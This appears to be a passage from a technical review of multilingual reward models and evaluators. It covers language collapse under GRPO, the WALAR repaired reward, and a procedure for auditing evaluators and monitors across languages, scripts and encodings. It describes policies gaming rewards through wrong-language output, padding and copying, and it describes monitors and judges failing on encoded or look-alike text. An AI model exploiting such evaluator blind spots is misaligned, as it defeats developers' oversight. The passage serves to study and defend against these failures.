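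The form of the score also makes a collapse into one language likely, since the best-scoring output is the same whichever language is requested. This can happen even if MetricX-24 does not prefer wrong languages as such, and the published examples show no such preference. In five of them, Liu and colleagues give its scores for a fluent output in the wrong language and for an output in the right language that adds material not in the source. Scores run from −25 to 0, with 0 the best.

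| Request | Wrong-language output | Its score | Score of the padded output in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese (gymnastics) | Korean | −2.36 | −2.05 |
| English to Spanish | Portuguese | −1.85 | −3.11 |
| English to Polish | Slovak | −3.52 | −3.17 |
| English to Chinese (doorbells) | Japanese | −3.59 | −3.70 |
| French to German | Italian | −0.35 | −0.29 |

The wrong-language output scores higher in two of the five examples and lower in three, mostly by small margins. The Korean sentence in the first row beat a Chinese attempt on both MetricX-24 and xCOMET, but that attempt was weak. It contained the translation twice, apparently because MetricX-24 treats the second copy as a reference, and it rendered USA Gymnastics as a general sports association. None of the five examples includes a score for a correct translation into the requested language, so they show only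 that the metric does not heavily penalize the wrong language. The whisky heading, scored by a different metric, shows a wrong-language output scoring higher than a correct translation.

A scorer's tolerance of the wrong language may be enough to cause the collapse, because a multilingual model writes some languages much better than others. Suppose the prompt asks for Swahili and a group of eight contains some clumsy Swahili and some fluent English. If the scorer gives the English higher scores for its fluency, even though it fails the task, GRPO makes English more likely. When the source is in English, the model can score higher still by hardly translating. In the doorbell example, an English paraphrase of the English source scored −0.66, well above both the Japanese and the Chinese. A score gap between languages would add to this pressure.

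### Repairing the reward

The repaired reward, which Liu and colleagues call WALAR, has three parts:

r = −25, if the output is in the wrong language

r = q + 20F, if it is in the right one

Here q is the MetricX-24 score, between −25 and 0, and F is a word-alignment score between 0 and 1. The language check uses GlotLID, a detector that covers more than 1,600 languages, although detectors make errors. An output in the wrong language gets the lowest possible reward however well it reads. If one output in a group of eight fails the check and the other seven score equally well, the failing output gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets 0.38.

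Liu and colleagues trained the same model with one, two and all three parts of the reward. They measured quality with spBLEU, a form of BLEU that counts overlapping word pieces, so it works across many scripts.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU out of the seven languages | spBLEU into the seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 18.81 |
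| Quality score | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 3.27 |
| Quality score and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 13.71 |
| All three parts | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 20.87 |

The language check solved most of the language problem, but the translations still overlapped less with the references than before training. Their xCOMET scores rose by several points, though xCOMET had its own weaknesses. Liu and colleagues blame the lower overlap on over-translation, since MetricX-24 often fails to penalise added material. Extra length can't be the whole explanation, because these outputs were slightly shorter than the starting model's. The quality score also had weaknesses within the requested language, which the model could exploit during training once the language check had blocked the easiest way to gain reward.

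Word alignment addresses them by matching words in the source with words in the output. Liu and colleagues take a vector for each word from BGE-M3, a multilingual model, and count a pair as aligned if the two vectors are similar enough in both directions. If a source of m words and an output of n words have a aligned pairs, then

precision = a/n, recall = a/m, and F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

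Padding lowers precision, and omission lowers recall. For example, suppose 9 words of a 10-word source have matches. In a 10-word output, precision and recall are both 0.9, so F is 0.9 and contributes 18 points. If the output grows to 15 words with no new matches, precision drops to 0.6, F to 0.72 and the contribution to 14.4. This 3.6-point loss is larger than any difference between MetricX-24 scores in the table of five examples.

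Word alignment cannot replace the language check, because BGE-M3 also works across languages and would align a faithful Korean translation well even if the request was for Chinese. Alignment also rewards copying, since a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. Liu and colleagues found that this could lead to code-switching, which GlotLID alone often missed. They therefore added MaskLID, which finds passages in a second language, and removed those passages before checking the language and the alignment, so that copied words add nothing to the alignment score.

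The weight of 20 came from trial and error. As the weight rose from 0 to 20, average spBLEU on a validation set climbed from 12.88 to 19.71, while the learned metrics mostly declined slightly. At 25, all of them got worse. Liu and colleagues prioritized spBLEU, partly because a learned metric similar to the one in the reward may share its errors.

Evaluators that were not used to compute the reward agreed that the final model had improved. Its average score from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was prompted to judge translations against references, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. Native speakers also compared the trained model with its starting version on two language pairs. They preferred the trained model in 42 per cent of cases from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, with 34 per cent ties, and in 51 per cent from English to Kannada, with 39 per cent ties.

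Some wrong-language output remained, mainly for less common target languages. The share of outputs in the right language rose from 83 per cent to nearly 100 for Swahili, but only from 90 to 93 per cent for translation from English into all the test languages. This is possibly because GRPO provides no training signal when all eight outputs in a group are in the wrong language and score −25, so the check can't introduce a language that the model never produces.

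Developers can include reference translations in the reward when they have them. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that training on COMET-type scores alone made BLEU fall rapidly, as the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. The remedy was to add BLEU to the reward. In the earlier *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), Shu, Yoo and Ha trained on BLEURT with references. BLEU fell in their runs too, but human raters found that the translations conveyed the source more fully. Each of their models translated from a single language into English, so it had little chance of drifting into another language. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether a reference would keep a multilingual model in the requested language.

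### The missing test of general-purpose reward models

Unlike these scorers, a general-purpose reward model takes the user's prompt as input. Given an English question, or an explicit request for English, it has the information it needs to mark down an answer in Hindi, but whether it does so depends on its training. The translation results therefore don't necessarily apply to a reward model that scores Hindi above English on average.

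No published experiment appears to test this case directly. Such an experiment would optimise a policy against a general-purpose reward model with a measured language bias, allow the policy to respond in any language, and record which languages it used. Two recent projects come close.

Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, deliberately put answers in several languages into the same GRPO group. Their reward measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer, and they found that exact translations got systematically different scores depending on the pair of languages. They estimated the typical score for each pair from 30 translated examples and corrected for it during training. They also assigned a language to each answer and set the reward to zero if the model used a different one. Both precautions are sensible, but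 they prevent the free drift that the missing experiment would need to measure.

The other project, *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, 2026), found that a strict answer checker rejected 64 per cent of one model's correct answers to Japanese problems, compared with 12 per cent for English and 7 per cent for Chinese. Nearly all the rejected Japanese answers had the number in angle brackets, so the bias came from a formatting habit rather than the language itself. In a small GRPO run with a strict checker, accuracy rose from 65 to 74 per cent, but the difference in error rates between languages stayed large. The evaluation covered only 17 prompts and did not record which language the model wrote in.

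## Auditing an evaluator across languages, scripts and encodings

Before training starts, a developer can run a *coverage audit* to check how an evaluator handles each kind of text that the policy might write. The developer gives the evaluator the same content in many forms and compares the results. An evaluator's *coverage* is the range of languages, scripts and encodings in which someone has shown its judgments to be reliable, so untested forms are outside it.

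### The audit step by step

1. List the forms that the policy can produce. Sample many outputs from the starting model on the training prompts, and record every language, script and mixture that appears. Add forms that the model can write on request, because training can make rare behaviour common.
2. Build matched items. Each item is a question with an answer, written in a reference language and in every form on the list. Make a second copy of each answer with a planted flaw, such as a wrong number or a reversed claim.
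3. Score all the items with the evaluator set up as it will be in training, including the same instructions and the same threshold.
4. For each form, calculate the *score gap* (the intact answers' average score minus their average in the reference language), the *detection rate* (how often the intact answer scores higher than its flawed copy) and the *acceptance rate* (how often a flawed answer passes the threshold).
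5. Repeat the measurements with code-switched text, transliteration, unusual scripts and simple encodings.
6. Ask fluent speakers to check a sample of the items in each form.
7. Mark each form as covered, uncovered or untested, using limits chosen before seeing the results.

A detection rate near 50 per cent means the evaluator is guessing. For a monitor, the detection rate is the share of planted misbehaviour that it flags. The audit should also measure the monitor's false-alarm rate on honest text, because a monitor that flagged everything in Kazakh would be useless even though it caught all the planted misbehaviour.

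### Building matched items

The auditor can match the items by translating the whole conversation, so that a Hindi question gets a Hindi answer, or by translating only the answer and keeping the question in English. A fair evaluator should show no gap when the whole conversation is translated, but it should mark down a Hindi answer to an English question when nobody requested Hindi. Even a gap of zero is therefore a warning sign when only the answer is translated. This second method is closer to what happens within a GRPO group, and its gap is the g in the odds formula. Zhou and colleagues, whose results come below, translated whole conversations.

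Translation errors can look like evaluator errors. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely reused set of better and worse answers in 23 languages, made by translating the English benchmark RewardBench with Google Translate. People then checked the translations and removed bad items. When native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish judged a sample, they agreed with the original preference in 80 to 87 per cent of cases before this refinement and 94 to 98 per cent after it. Part of the improvement came from correcting labels where some annotators had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Reward models also scored 1 to 3 points better on Google's translations than on those of a weaker system, so a small gap in accuracy between two languages may come from the quality of the translations.

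The audit also needs to measure how much scores vary when the language stays the same. Kumar (2026), a different paper also called *Lost in Translation*, tested whether ten language models show less stereotyping in other languages than in English. Kumar reworded the English items to measure how much rewording alone moves scores, and planted known shifts to confirm that the test could detect them. The average stereotype score was lower than in English in all 70 combinations of model and language, but the difference clearly exceeded the effect of rewording only in Hindi, Korean and Swahili. An audit of an evaluator can use the same two controls.

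An evaluator can agree with itself across languages and still be unreliable, since one that accepts every answer is perfectly consistent. *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) pairs each question with either its correct answer or a wrong one, with equal probability, so that an evaluator that accepts everything scores 50 per cent.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer audits a reward model with 200 matched items and sets the threshold so that 20 per cent of the flawed English answers pass. The developer decides in advance to count a form as covered only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lies within 1 point of zero for its score gap, above 85 per cent for its detection rate and below 30 per cent for its acceptance rate.

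The interval for the score gap is

mean difference ± 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between matched items and n is the number of items. With s = 3 and n = 200, the margin is 0.42 points. The intervals for the two rates use Wilson's method, which stays accurate when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent.

| Form | Score gap | Flaws detected | Flawed answers accepted | Mark |
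|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | reference | 94% (90 to 97) | 20% (15 to 26) | covered |
| Polish | +0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) | 92% (87 to 95) | 22% (17 to 28) | covered |
| Hindi | +1.8 (1.4 to 2.2) | 90% (85 to 93) | 32% (26 to 39) | uncovered |
| Kazakh | +0.3 (−0.1 to 0.7) | 62% (55 to 68) | 35% (29 to 42) | uncovered |
| Letter-shifted English | −6.0 (−6.4 to −5.6) | 52% (45 to 59) | 2% (1 to 5) | uncovered |
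| Romanised Hindi | none | none | none | untested |

The evaluator fails on Hindi and Kazakh for different reasons. It distinguishes good Hindi from bad but scores all of it too high, which a fixed correction might repair. Its average score for Kazakh looks about right, but it misses over a third of the planted flaws, and no correction to the average will help. The encoded English scores so low that training would probably steer the policy away from it. However, the evaluator's judgments of the encoded content are no better than guesses, so a high score for an encoded answer would give the developer no information about its quality.

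Small samples are rarely enough to show whether an evaluator can judge a form. If the evaluator detected 27 of 30 flaws, the rate would again be 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval would run from 74 to 97 per cent. The form should remain "untested" until the developer has more items. In an audit of 40 forms, about two of the 95 per cent intervals for any one measurement will miss the true value by chance, so the developer should check a surprising result near a limit with a second sample.

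Matching items across languages greatly reduces the number needed. In Zhou and colleagues' data, after removing each language's average, 81 per cent of the remaining variation in scores came from differences between items that all the languages shared. Comparing the same item in two languages cancels that part and leaves 19 per cent, so an unmatched comparison would need roughly five times as many items for the same precision.

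### Higher scores for languages with less data

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest study discussed here of how absolute scores change with language. They gave eight evaluators the same conversations in 23 languages, with about 100 items per language in each of four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Four were prompted judges (Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B), and four were reward models (URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, BTRM-Qwen-2-7B, Skywork-Gemma-27B and Skywork-LLaMA-8B).

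The judges' average scores ran from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi on a scale of 1 to 5, with English at 3.25. The reward models use different scales, so Zhou and colleagues converted the scores to standard deviations. Greek had the highest average, at 0.54, and English the lowest, at −0.54. These averages had a rank correlation of −0.81 with each language's share of web text. The differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight evaluators.

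The average pattern has exceptions. On reasoning questions, Skywork-Gemma gave English the highest score of all 23 languages. Indonesian, which has far less web text than English, came second to last in the reward models' overall ranking. The correlation between two evaluators' language averages was 0.59 for a pair built on the same base model and close to zero for some other pairs. A developer therefore can't assume that gaps measured on one reward model apply to another.

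Zhou and colleagues measured the gap using the worse answer from each pair, to avoid scores bunching at the top of the scale. A bad answer can score higher in Hindi because the evaluator favours Hindi or because it misses the answer's flaws. Two of their other results suggest that missed flaws account for some of the gap. Skywork-LLaMA ranked 99 per cent of English chat pairs correctly but only 83 per cent of Hindi pairs and 74 per cent of Hebrew pairs. Scores also varied most in English, as they would if the evaluator separated good answers from bad ones most sharply in that language. The gap could be smaller for good answers, so the audit scores intact and flawed copies separately.

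Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model trained with such an evaluator could learn to raise its reward by changing language. They infer this from the scores, since they did not train a policy. Their translated conversations also do not show how the same reward models would score a Hindi answer to an English question.

### Why a ranking test misses a constant bonus

Developers usually validate reward models by *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. A constant bonus for a language has no effect on this measure. If r₁ is the score of the better answer, r₂ the score of the worse one and b the bonus, then

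r₁ + b > r₂ + b exactly when r₁ > r₂

The bonus cancels, as it does in a GRPO group whose answers are all in one language. It matters when answers in different languages are compared with each other, or when a developer checks each score against a fixed threshold.

One of the test questions was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" The better answer challenged the premise and the worse one accepted it. Skywork-LLaMA ranked them correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian, so a single threshold blocked the English version and passed the Ukrainian one. Across all the safety items, its pairwise accuracy was 93 per cent in English and 87 per cent in Ukrainian, while its acceptance rate rose from 23 per cent in English to 67 per cent in Ukrainian.

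That is a difference of 44 points, although Zhou and colleagues give 43 as the largest difference between languages. The 43.0 is the entry for harder chat in a table with one row per category. Each row seems to average the four reward models, because the table's percentage reductions match its before-and-after figures only if the percentages were averaged separately. The 44 points come from a single model on safety, where the four-model average was 36.9, so 43 is better read as the largest category average than as the maximum for any one model.

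Sampling error affects both figures. With 100 items in each language, the 44-point difference has a 95 per cent interval of about 32 to 56 points, or narrower if the calculation accounts for the matched items. Picking the highest and lowest of many languages also exaggerates the spread. If an evaluator's true acceptance rate were 50 per cent in all 23 languages, and each language had its own random sample of 100 answers, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically differ by 19 points. Matched items reduce this effect considerably, and it is too small to explain an average of 43 points.

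The paper's abstract describes evaluators with accuracy above 90 per cent, but only one of the eight, BTRM-Qwen, averaged more than 90 per cent pairwise accuracy across chat and safety. URM-LLaMA ranked only 56 per cent of the Hebrew chat pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. A ranking test would have caught that failure, so an audit needs the detection rate as well as the score gap.

### Correcting the scores

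The obvious correction is to subtract each language's average bonus, which is equivalent to giving every language its own threshold. Zhou and colleagues tried this on the four reward models, and the average gap between the most and least accepted languages fell from 33.4 to 11.6 points. The correction also removed all variation in average scores between languages, but it would do that to any data because it sets the averages equal.

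Some of the remaining 11.6 points may be sampling noise. A fixed correction can't remove the rest. English scores are more spread out than Persian or Hindi ones, so pass rates will still differ at some thresholds after the averages match. The evaluators also scored particular items differently depending on the language, which accounted for the 19 per cent of variation left over in the matched comparison.

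Separate thresholds for each language depend on identifying the language correctly. For Skywork-LLaMA on safety prompts, the threshold that accepted half of the answers was −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi. When Zhou and colleagues mixed the two languages and applied the English threshold, 75 per cent of the answers passed. The language identifier labelled 44 per cent of the mixed prompts as English, so the overall acceptance rate would be lower than 75 per cent if the rest were judged by the Hindi threshold. An audit of an evaluator corrected in this way should test the language identifier too, and the acceptance rate it reports should reflect the identifier's errors.

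### What uncertainty explains

Most models perform worse in languages with less training data, so the higher scores are unexpected. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an evaluator may give higher scores when it is less certain what good text looks like. They measured uncertainty as *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the evaluator's base model gives each token, summed over the answer. When they pooled the four reward models, languages with more total surprise tended to receive higher scores (rank correlation 0.81). The correlation for individual models ranged from 0.35 to 0.67.

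This measure is hard to separate from the number of tokens. For the base model of URM-LLaMA, the average Hebrew answer had 2.6 times the total surprise of the English one, but the surprise per token was almost the same, at 33.97 and 33.52. The difference in the totals therefore comes almost entirely from Hebrew breaking into more tokens. Zhou and colleagues reasonably defend the total as a measure of how surprising the same content is in each language, but an evaluator that simply favoured texts with more tokens would produce the same correlation. The per-token values also suggest a problem in the calculation, because a model that guessed evenly among about 128,000 possible tokens would have a surprise of only about 12 per token.

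Other measures of uncertainty support the idea more directly. One is the disagreement among five separate judgments, with reasons, from a prompted judge. Across languages, this disagreement had a correlation with the average score of 0.68 for Qwen and 0.65 for Llama, but for individual answers the correlation was only 0.19 and 0.24.

If uncertainty alone caused leniency, more surprising answers should also score higher within a single language. In the harder chat category, they scored higher in all 23 languages with BTRM-Qwen but lower in all 23 with URM-LLaMA. After Zhou and colleagues allowed for surprise, language still predicted the score in 15 of 16 combinations of model and category. Uncertainty therefore plausibly contributes to leniency, but a developer still needs to measure the gap for each language.

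### Newer judges

Zhou and colleagues also tested two judges that they call frontier models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Both favoured languages with less web text, and their acceptance rates differed between languages by 14 to 33 points. Both models are from 2025 and are now old.

Stronger judges can be much more consistent across languages. *Lost in Translation*, which tested judges on images and text, found that GPT-5 picked the better answer 81.7 per cent of the time in English and 80.6 per cent in Kazakh. Some cheaper models did poorly in every language, including English. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 40.8 per cent, partly because verdicts in the wrong format counted as errors, and its English score was no better than its average. Without the English baseline, an auditor could mistake its low scores in other languages for a language problem.

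The most recent comparison is *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, November 2026). Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. The paper compares it with Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 on 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages. For each question, the models saw the correct answer once and a wrong answer once, and judged whether each was correct. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and wrong answers. The low-resource group contains Albanian, Burmese, Odia, Swahili, Tajik, Welsh and Yoruba.

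| Judge | English | Average of seven low-resource languages | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.3% | 95.6% | 93.1% |
| Jev | 93.6% | 84.4% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 76.1% | 68.8% |

GPT-6.1 lost less than 2 points between English and the low-resource group, while Jev lost about 9 and Qwen about 14. Most of Jev's new errors came from accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English. These made up 8.25 per cent of its judgments in the low-resource languages, compared with 1.03 per cent for GPT-6.1. Since half of the answers were wrong, Jev newly accepted about one wrong answer in six and GPT-6.1 about one in fifty. Qwen erred mainly by rejecting correct answers. An audit therefore has to measure the direction of the error as well as its size, because less data does not make every evaluator more lenient.

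GPT-6.1 was less impressive at rating the overall quality of an answer. On a dataset of human ratings in 47 language varieties, its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.30, compared with 0.29 for Jev and 0.31 for Qwen. Liu, Fan and Fu did not test whether GPT-6.1 gives matched answers the same rating in every language. A model that does well on questions with a definite answer could still show a score gap between languages when it grades essays or conversations.

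The best judge may also be too expensive to use in training. On the multiple-choice questions, 1,000 judgments cost 82 cents with GPT-6.1 and under 3 cents with Jev. A GRPO run that samples 64 outputs per prompt needs a million judgments after about 15,600 prompts, and those would cost roughly $820 with GPT-6.1 and $26 with Jev. Longer answers and rubrics would cost more. A developer can combine the two judges. When Liu, Fan and Fu sent the tenth of the judgments with the lowest confidence to GPT-6.1, balanced accuracy rose from 89.6 to 92.7 per cent. The audit should then test the combined system, since confidence may be less reliable in some languages.

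An auditor can also find and correct errors by asking the judge about several translations of an item. Fu and Lu had a judge evaluate each item in several languages, then showed it its conflicting verdicts and reasons and asked it to decide again. On a test of causal reasoning, accuracy rose from 82.8 to 85.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 85.5 to 88.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method requires several judgments per item, so it probably suits an audit better than a training run.

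Translating the judge's instructions seems to matter little. Jev's balanced accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was 89.4 per cent with English instructions and 89.2 per cent with instructions in the language of the question. Zhou and colleagues gave their prompted judges a translated rubric in each language. The rubric's language could have contributed to their score gaps, but Jev's results suggest it is unlikely to be the main cause. The reward models had no rubric.

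### Reward models built for many languages

A good multilingual benchmark score is not enough to show that a reward model avoids the problem. Gureja and colleagues tested 25 models on M-RewardBench, and all did worse in other languages than in English. Prompted judges lost 3 per cent on average, while models that output a score directly and models trained on preferences without a separate reward model each lost more than 8 per cent. URM-LLaMA lost about 21 points on chat but 3 on safety. Because M-RewardBench measures pairwise accuracy, it can show where an evaluator ranks badly but not where it adds a constant bonus to responses in a particular language. *MM-Eval* (2024) addresses this gap with a Language Consistency Index, which measures how evenly an evaluator scores parallel inputs across languages.

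*mR3* describes reward models trained for 72 languages, the widest coverage of any reward model at the time. After writing out their reasoning, they can score a single answer, compare two, or give a yes-or-no verdict. The developers began with more than 3 million examples in 125 languages and had a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, write judgments for the reward models to learn from. They kept an example only if GPT-OSS-120B judged it correctly with English instructions and reasoning, with translated instructions and English reasoning, and with both in the target language. They then removed examples that a smaller model always got right and selected 100,000 from the rest.

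The resulting models have 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and the 14-billion version outperformed GPT-OSS-120B on multilingual benchmarks. Human annotators in 12 languages often preferred the *mR3* models' reasoning to that of other reward models, including in languages absent from the training set. This is good evidence that deliberate training can improve judgments in languages with little data. English still worked best for both the instructions and the reasoning. The benchmarks used in the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B measure ranking, so a developer who wants to use *mR3* scores as a reward across languages still has to measure the gap in scores between languages.

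### Scripts and encodings

There is much less evidence on scripts and encodings. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading evaluators from late 2024 on versions of RewardBench with altered text but the same better answer in each pair. One test replaced letters in the prompts and answers with characters that look the same but have different computer codes. Two others encoded only the prompt, one by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet and the other by shifting it 2, and told the evaluator which code was used. The table shows pairwise accuracy before and after each change for five of the evaluators.

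| Evaluator | Look-alike characters | Prompt shifted by 13 | Prompt shifted by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 92% → 59% | 95% → 86% | 95% → 80% |
| Skywork-LLaMA-8B | 90% → 59% | 91% → 66% | 91% → 60% |
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 84% → 60% | 87% → 65% | 87% → 64% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 83% → 63% | 79% → 60% | 79% → 59% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% → 51% | 92% → 28% | 92% → 19% |

Look-alike characters reduced all five to between 51 and 63 per cent, close to guessing. Fluent speakers can't find this failure by reading, because the text looks normal to them. A program that lists the character codes in each item can find it.

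All five evaluators did at least slightly better on the 13-letter shift than on the 2-letter shift, possibly because the 13-letter shift is common on the web and the 2-letter shift is rare. GRM-Llama3-8B scored far below 50 per cent on both, so it systematically chose the worse answer. One reason may be that the benchmark includes harmful requests that are better refused, and an evaluator that can't read the request may score an answer that looks helpful above a refusal.

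The answers in both letter-shift tests were in ordinary English, so these figures don't show how an evaluator would score encoded answers. The figures also come from old models, and a current judge may decode a simple shift easily.

Wu and colleagues also made a reward model more robust by training it to give similar scores to an English text and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat items, the average loss of accuracy from all the alterations fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points, even though most of those alterations were not paraphrases. However, accuracy on unaltered chat items also fell, from 93.6 to 90.5 per cent. The same method might work with translations or scripts in place of paraphrases, but they did not test this.

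For transliteration, the human-rated dataset in the Jev study offers some reassurance. It includes Hindi, Urdu and Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters.

| Variety | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in its usual script | 68.0% | 65.4% | 61.8% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 81.6% | 83.3% | 70.5% |
| Urdu in its usual script | 77.0% | 76.6% | 78.6% |
| Urdu in Latin letters | 78.0% | 76.4% | 75.2% |

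All three judges chose the better answer more often in romanised Hindi than in ordinary Hindi, and the results for Urdu were similar in both scripts. But the questions and answers differed between the varieties, so easier items could explain the higher figures. Relying on one measurement can also be misleading. In romanised Egyptian Arabic, the judges chose the better answer 86 to 93 per cent of the time, but their graded ratings had a slightly negative correlation with the human ones. On this evidence, a developer might trust the judges to rank such answers but not to score them against a threshold.

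Simple encodings are the easiest forms to audit. A program can encode every item exactly without a translator, so the encoded version is certain to have the same content as the original. Anyone who reads English can check the decoded text. But the developer can't list in advance the codes that the policy will develop during training, so the developer has to repeat the audit with samples from the policy as training proceeds. Any new form counts as untested until someone can read it.

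## Why reasoning switches language when only the answer is scored

A coverage audit cannot explain every change of language, because an answer checker never receives the reasoning. As Sullivan and Koller point out, an answer-only reward puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought, yet models trained with one often change language partway through a problem. They may switch because the new language helps them solve more problems. The evidence for this is good when a model switches from a language it handles poorly to one it handles well, but much weaker when it alternates between two languages it can already use.

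### Switching before and after reinforcement learning

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, compared models from different stages of training on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, in Chinese and English versions. They counted a switch wherever the text changed between the two languages, ignoring formulas. English prompts produced almost none. Apart from one base model that tended to ramble, no model switched on more than 0.6 per cent of the English problems. Chinese prompts gave these results:

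| Model | Training | Problems with a switch | Tokens per switch | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | pretraining only | 14.8% | 668 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | adds examples and human preferences | 8.8% | 1,987 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | adds answer-only reward | 77.4% | 217 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | adds answer-only reward | 29.2% | 586 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | examples and human preferences | 8.4% | 3,575 | 0.08% |
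| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | reinforcement learning only | 10.9% | 7,049 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 27.1% | 688 | 0.38% |

The table only partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward is the critical stage. Fine-tuning on examples and preferences suppresses switching, and most models with later reinforcement learning switch more than the fine-tuned ones. But the Qwen base model switched about as often per token as QwQ-32B and R1, and it wrote more of its text outside Chinese than either. Its answers were also shorter, so each had less room for a switch. Part of the apparent rise after reinforcement learning may therefore be the base model's switching returning in longer answers.

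R1-Zero should be the cleanest test of reinforcement learning's effect, because DeepSeek applied it straight to a base model. DeepSeek reported language mixing in R1-Zero and rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, yet Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero switched on fewer problems than R1. They suggest that their decoding may be responsible, since they always took the model's most probable next token instead of sampling. However, more of R1-Zero's text was in the other language, so its switches must have lasted longer. Li and colleagues call their claim about reinforcement learning preliminary, because public models combine several training stages that they could not separate.

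Models can mix languages without reinforcement learning. Two smaller models trained to imitate R1's outputs switched languages on 21 and 24 per cent of the Chinese problems.

### A rise from 25 to 100 per cent

To observe the change during training, Li and colleagues took checkpoints from a GRPO run on a small model (1.5 billion parameters) and tested them on English MATH500 problems.

| Training step | Mixed-language responses | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
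|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none |

Their explanation is that mixed responses scored higher, so GRPO gave them positive advantages and made them more common. This fits the first four rows. But at step 1,200, mixed responses scored slightly lower than the rest, and by step 1,800 every response was mixed.

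Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, so each row probably describes only 64 responses. If so, only 9 responses at step 1,200 were in a single language, too few to tell whether the benefit of mixing had reversed, vanished or persisted. The overall rise in mixing is too large to be chance if the responses were independent. The 95 per cent interval is 16 to 37 per cent for 16 mixed responses out of 64, and 94 to 100 per cent for 64 out of 64.

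The comparison of scores is also weak because GRPO compares responses to the same problem, whereas Li and colleagues' figures compare each kind of response with the average of the whole sample. If the 64 responses came from several problems, the mixed ones may have been answers to easier problems. If they all came from one problem, the results may not hold for others.

Even at face value, the benefit seems too small to explain a complete takeover. Treating the scores at step 0 as success rates and keeping only the successes, as in the calculation from *RL's Razor*, raises the mixed share from 25 to 34 per cent, but by the end of training every response was mixed. A real benefit may have started the shift, and reinforcement learning's general tendency to settle on one way of writing may have finished it. Once every response was mixed, GRPO had no single-language responses left to reinforce.

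This model mixed languages in a quarter of its English answers before the run began, which is odd because the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models that imitated R1 never did so on English prompts. The difference could come from the small model itself, its sampling settings or the choice of problems, and any of these would make it doubtful that the run's results apply to larger models.

### Holding the reasoning to one language

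A more direct test is to prevent switching and measure accuracy. Li and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview Chinese prompts and blocked it from writing any English words. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points (p = 0.0017).

Some of this loss could come from the block itself. A model about to write "undefined" has to continue with a less likely word, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard constraint may reduce performance. The loss also does not show that mixing languages beats using a single strong one. Mixing probably helped by giving the model access to English, since with English prompts the same model hardly ever switched and solved 92.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 90.6 per cent when it mixed freely under Chinese prompts.

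The result reversed on 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance examination, where the model did better when it had to reason entirely in Chinese. Li and colleagues suggest that the model handles these problems better in Chinese, since its pretraining data would contain them mostly in that language, but that it still switched to English as it usually does. A habit that helps on most training problems can persist on problems where it lowers accuracy. The Gaokao result also eases the worry about blocking language switches, which evidently does not always lower accuracy.

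To separate useful switches from harmful ones, Li and colleagues then generated complete answers with and without a switch at a given point. They labelled a switch helpful if only the answer with it was correct, and harmful if only the answer without it was correct. Across 2,670 labelled points from the Gaokao problems, switching made no difference at 76 per cent, helped at 14 per cent and hurt at 10 per cent. They trained a small network, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the model's internal activity, and used its predictions to block or force switches.

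Accuracy rose slightly, by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 on the Gaokao problems. Each Gaokao test set held about 24 problems, so 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer per test set. The probe's score for choosing the right intervention was practically zero on the Gaokao test sets. Some switches do affect the answer, but this experiment is weak evidence that anyone can predict which ones.

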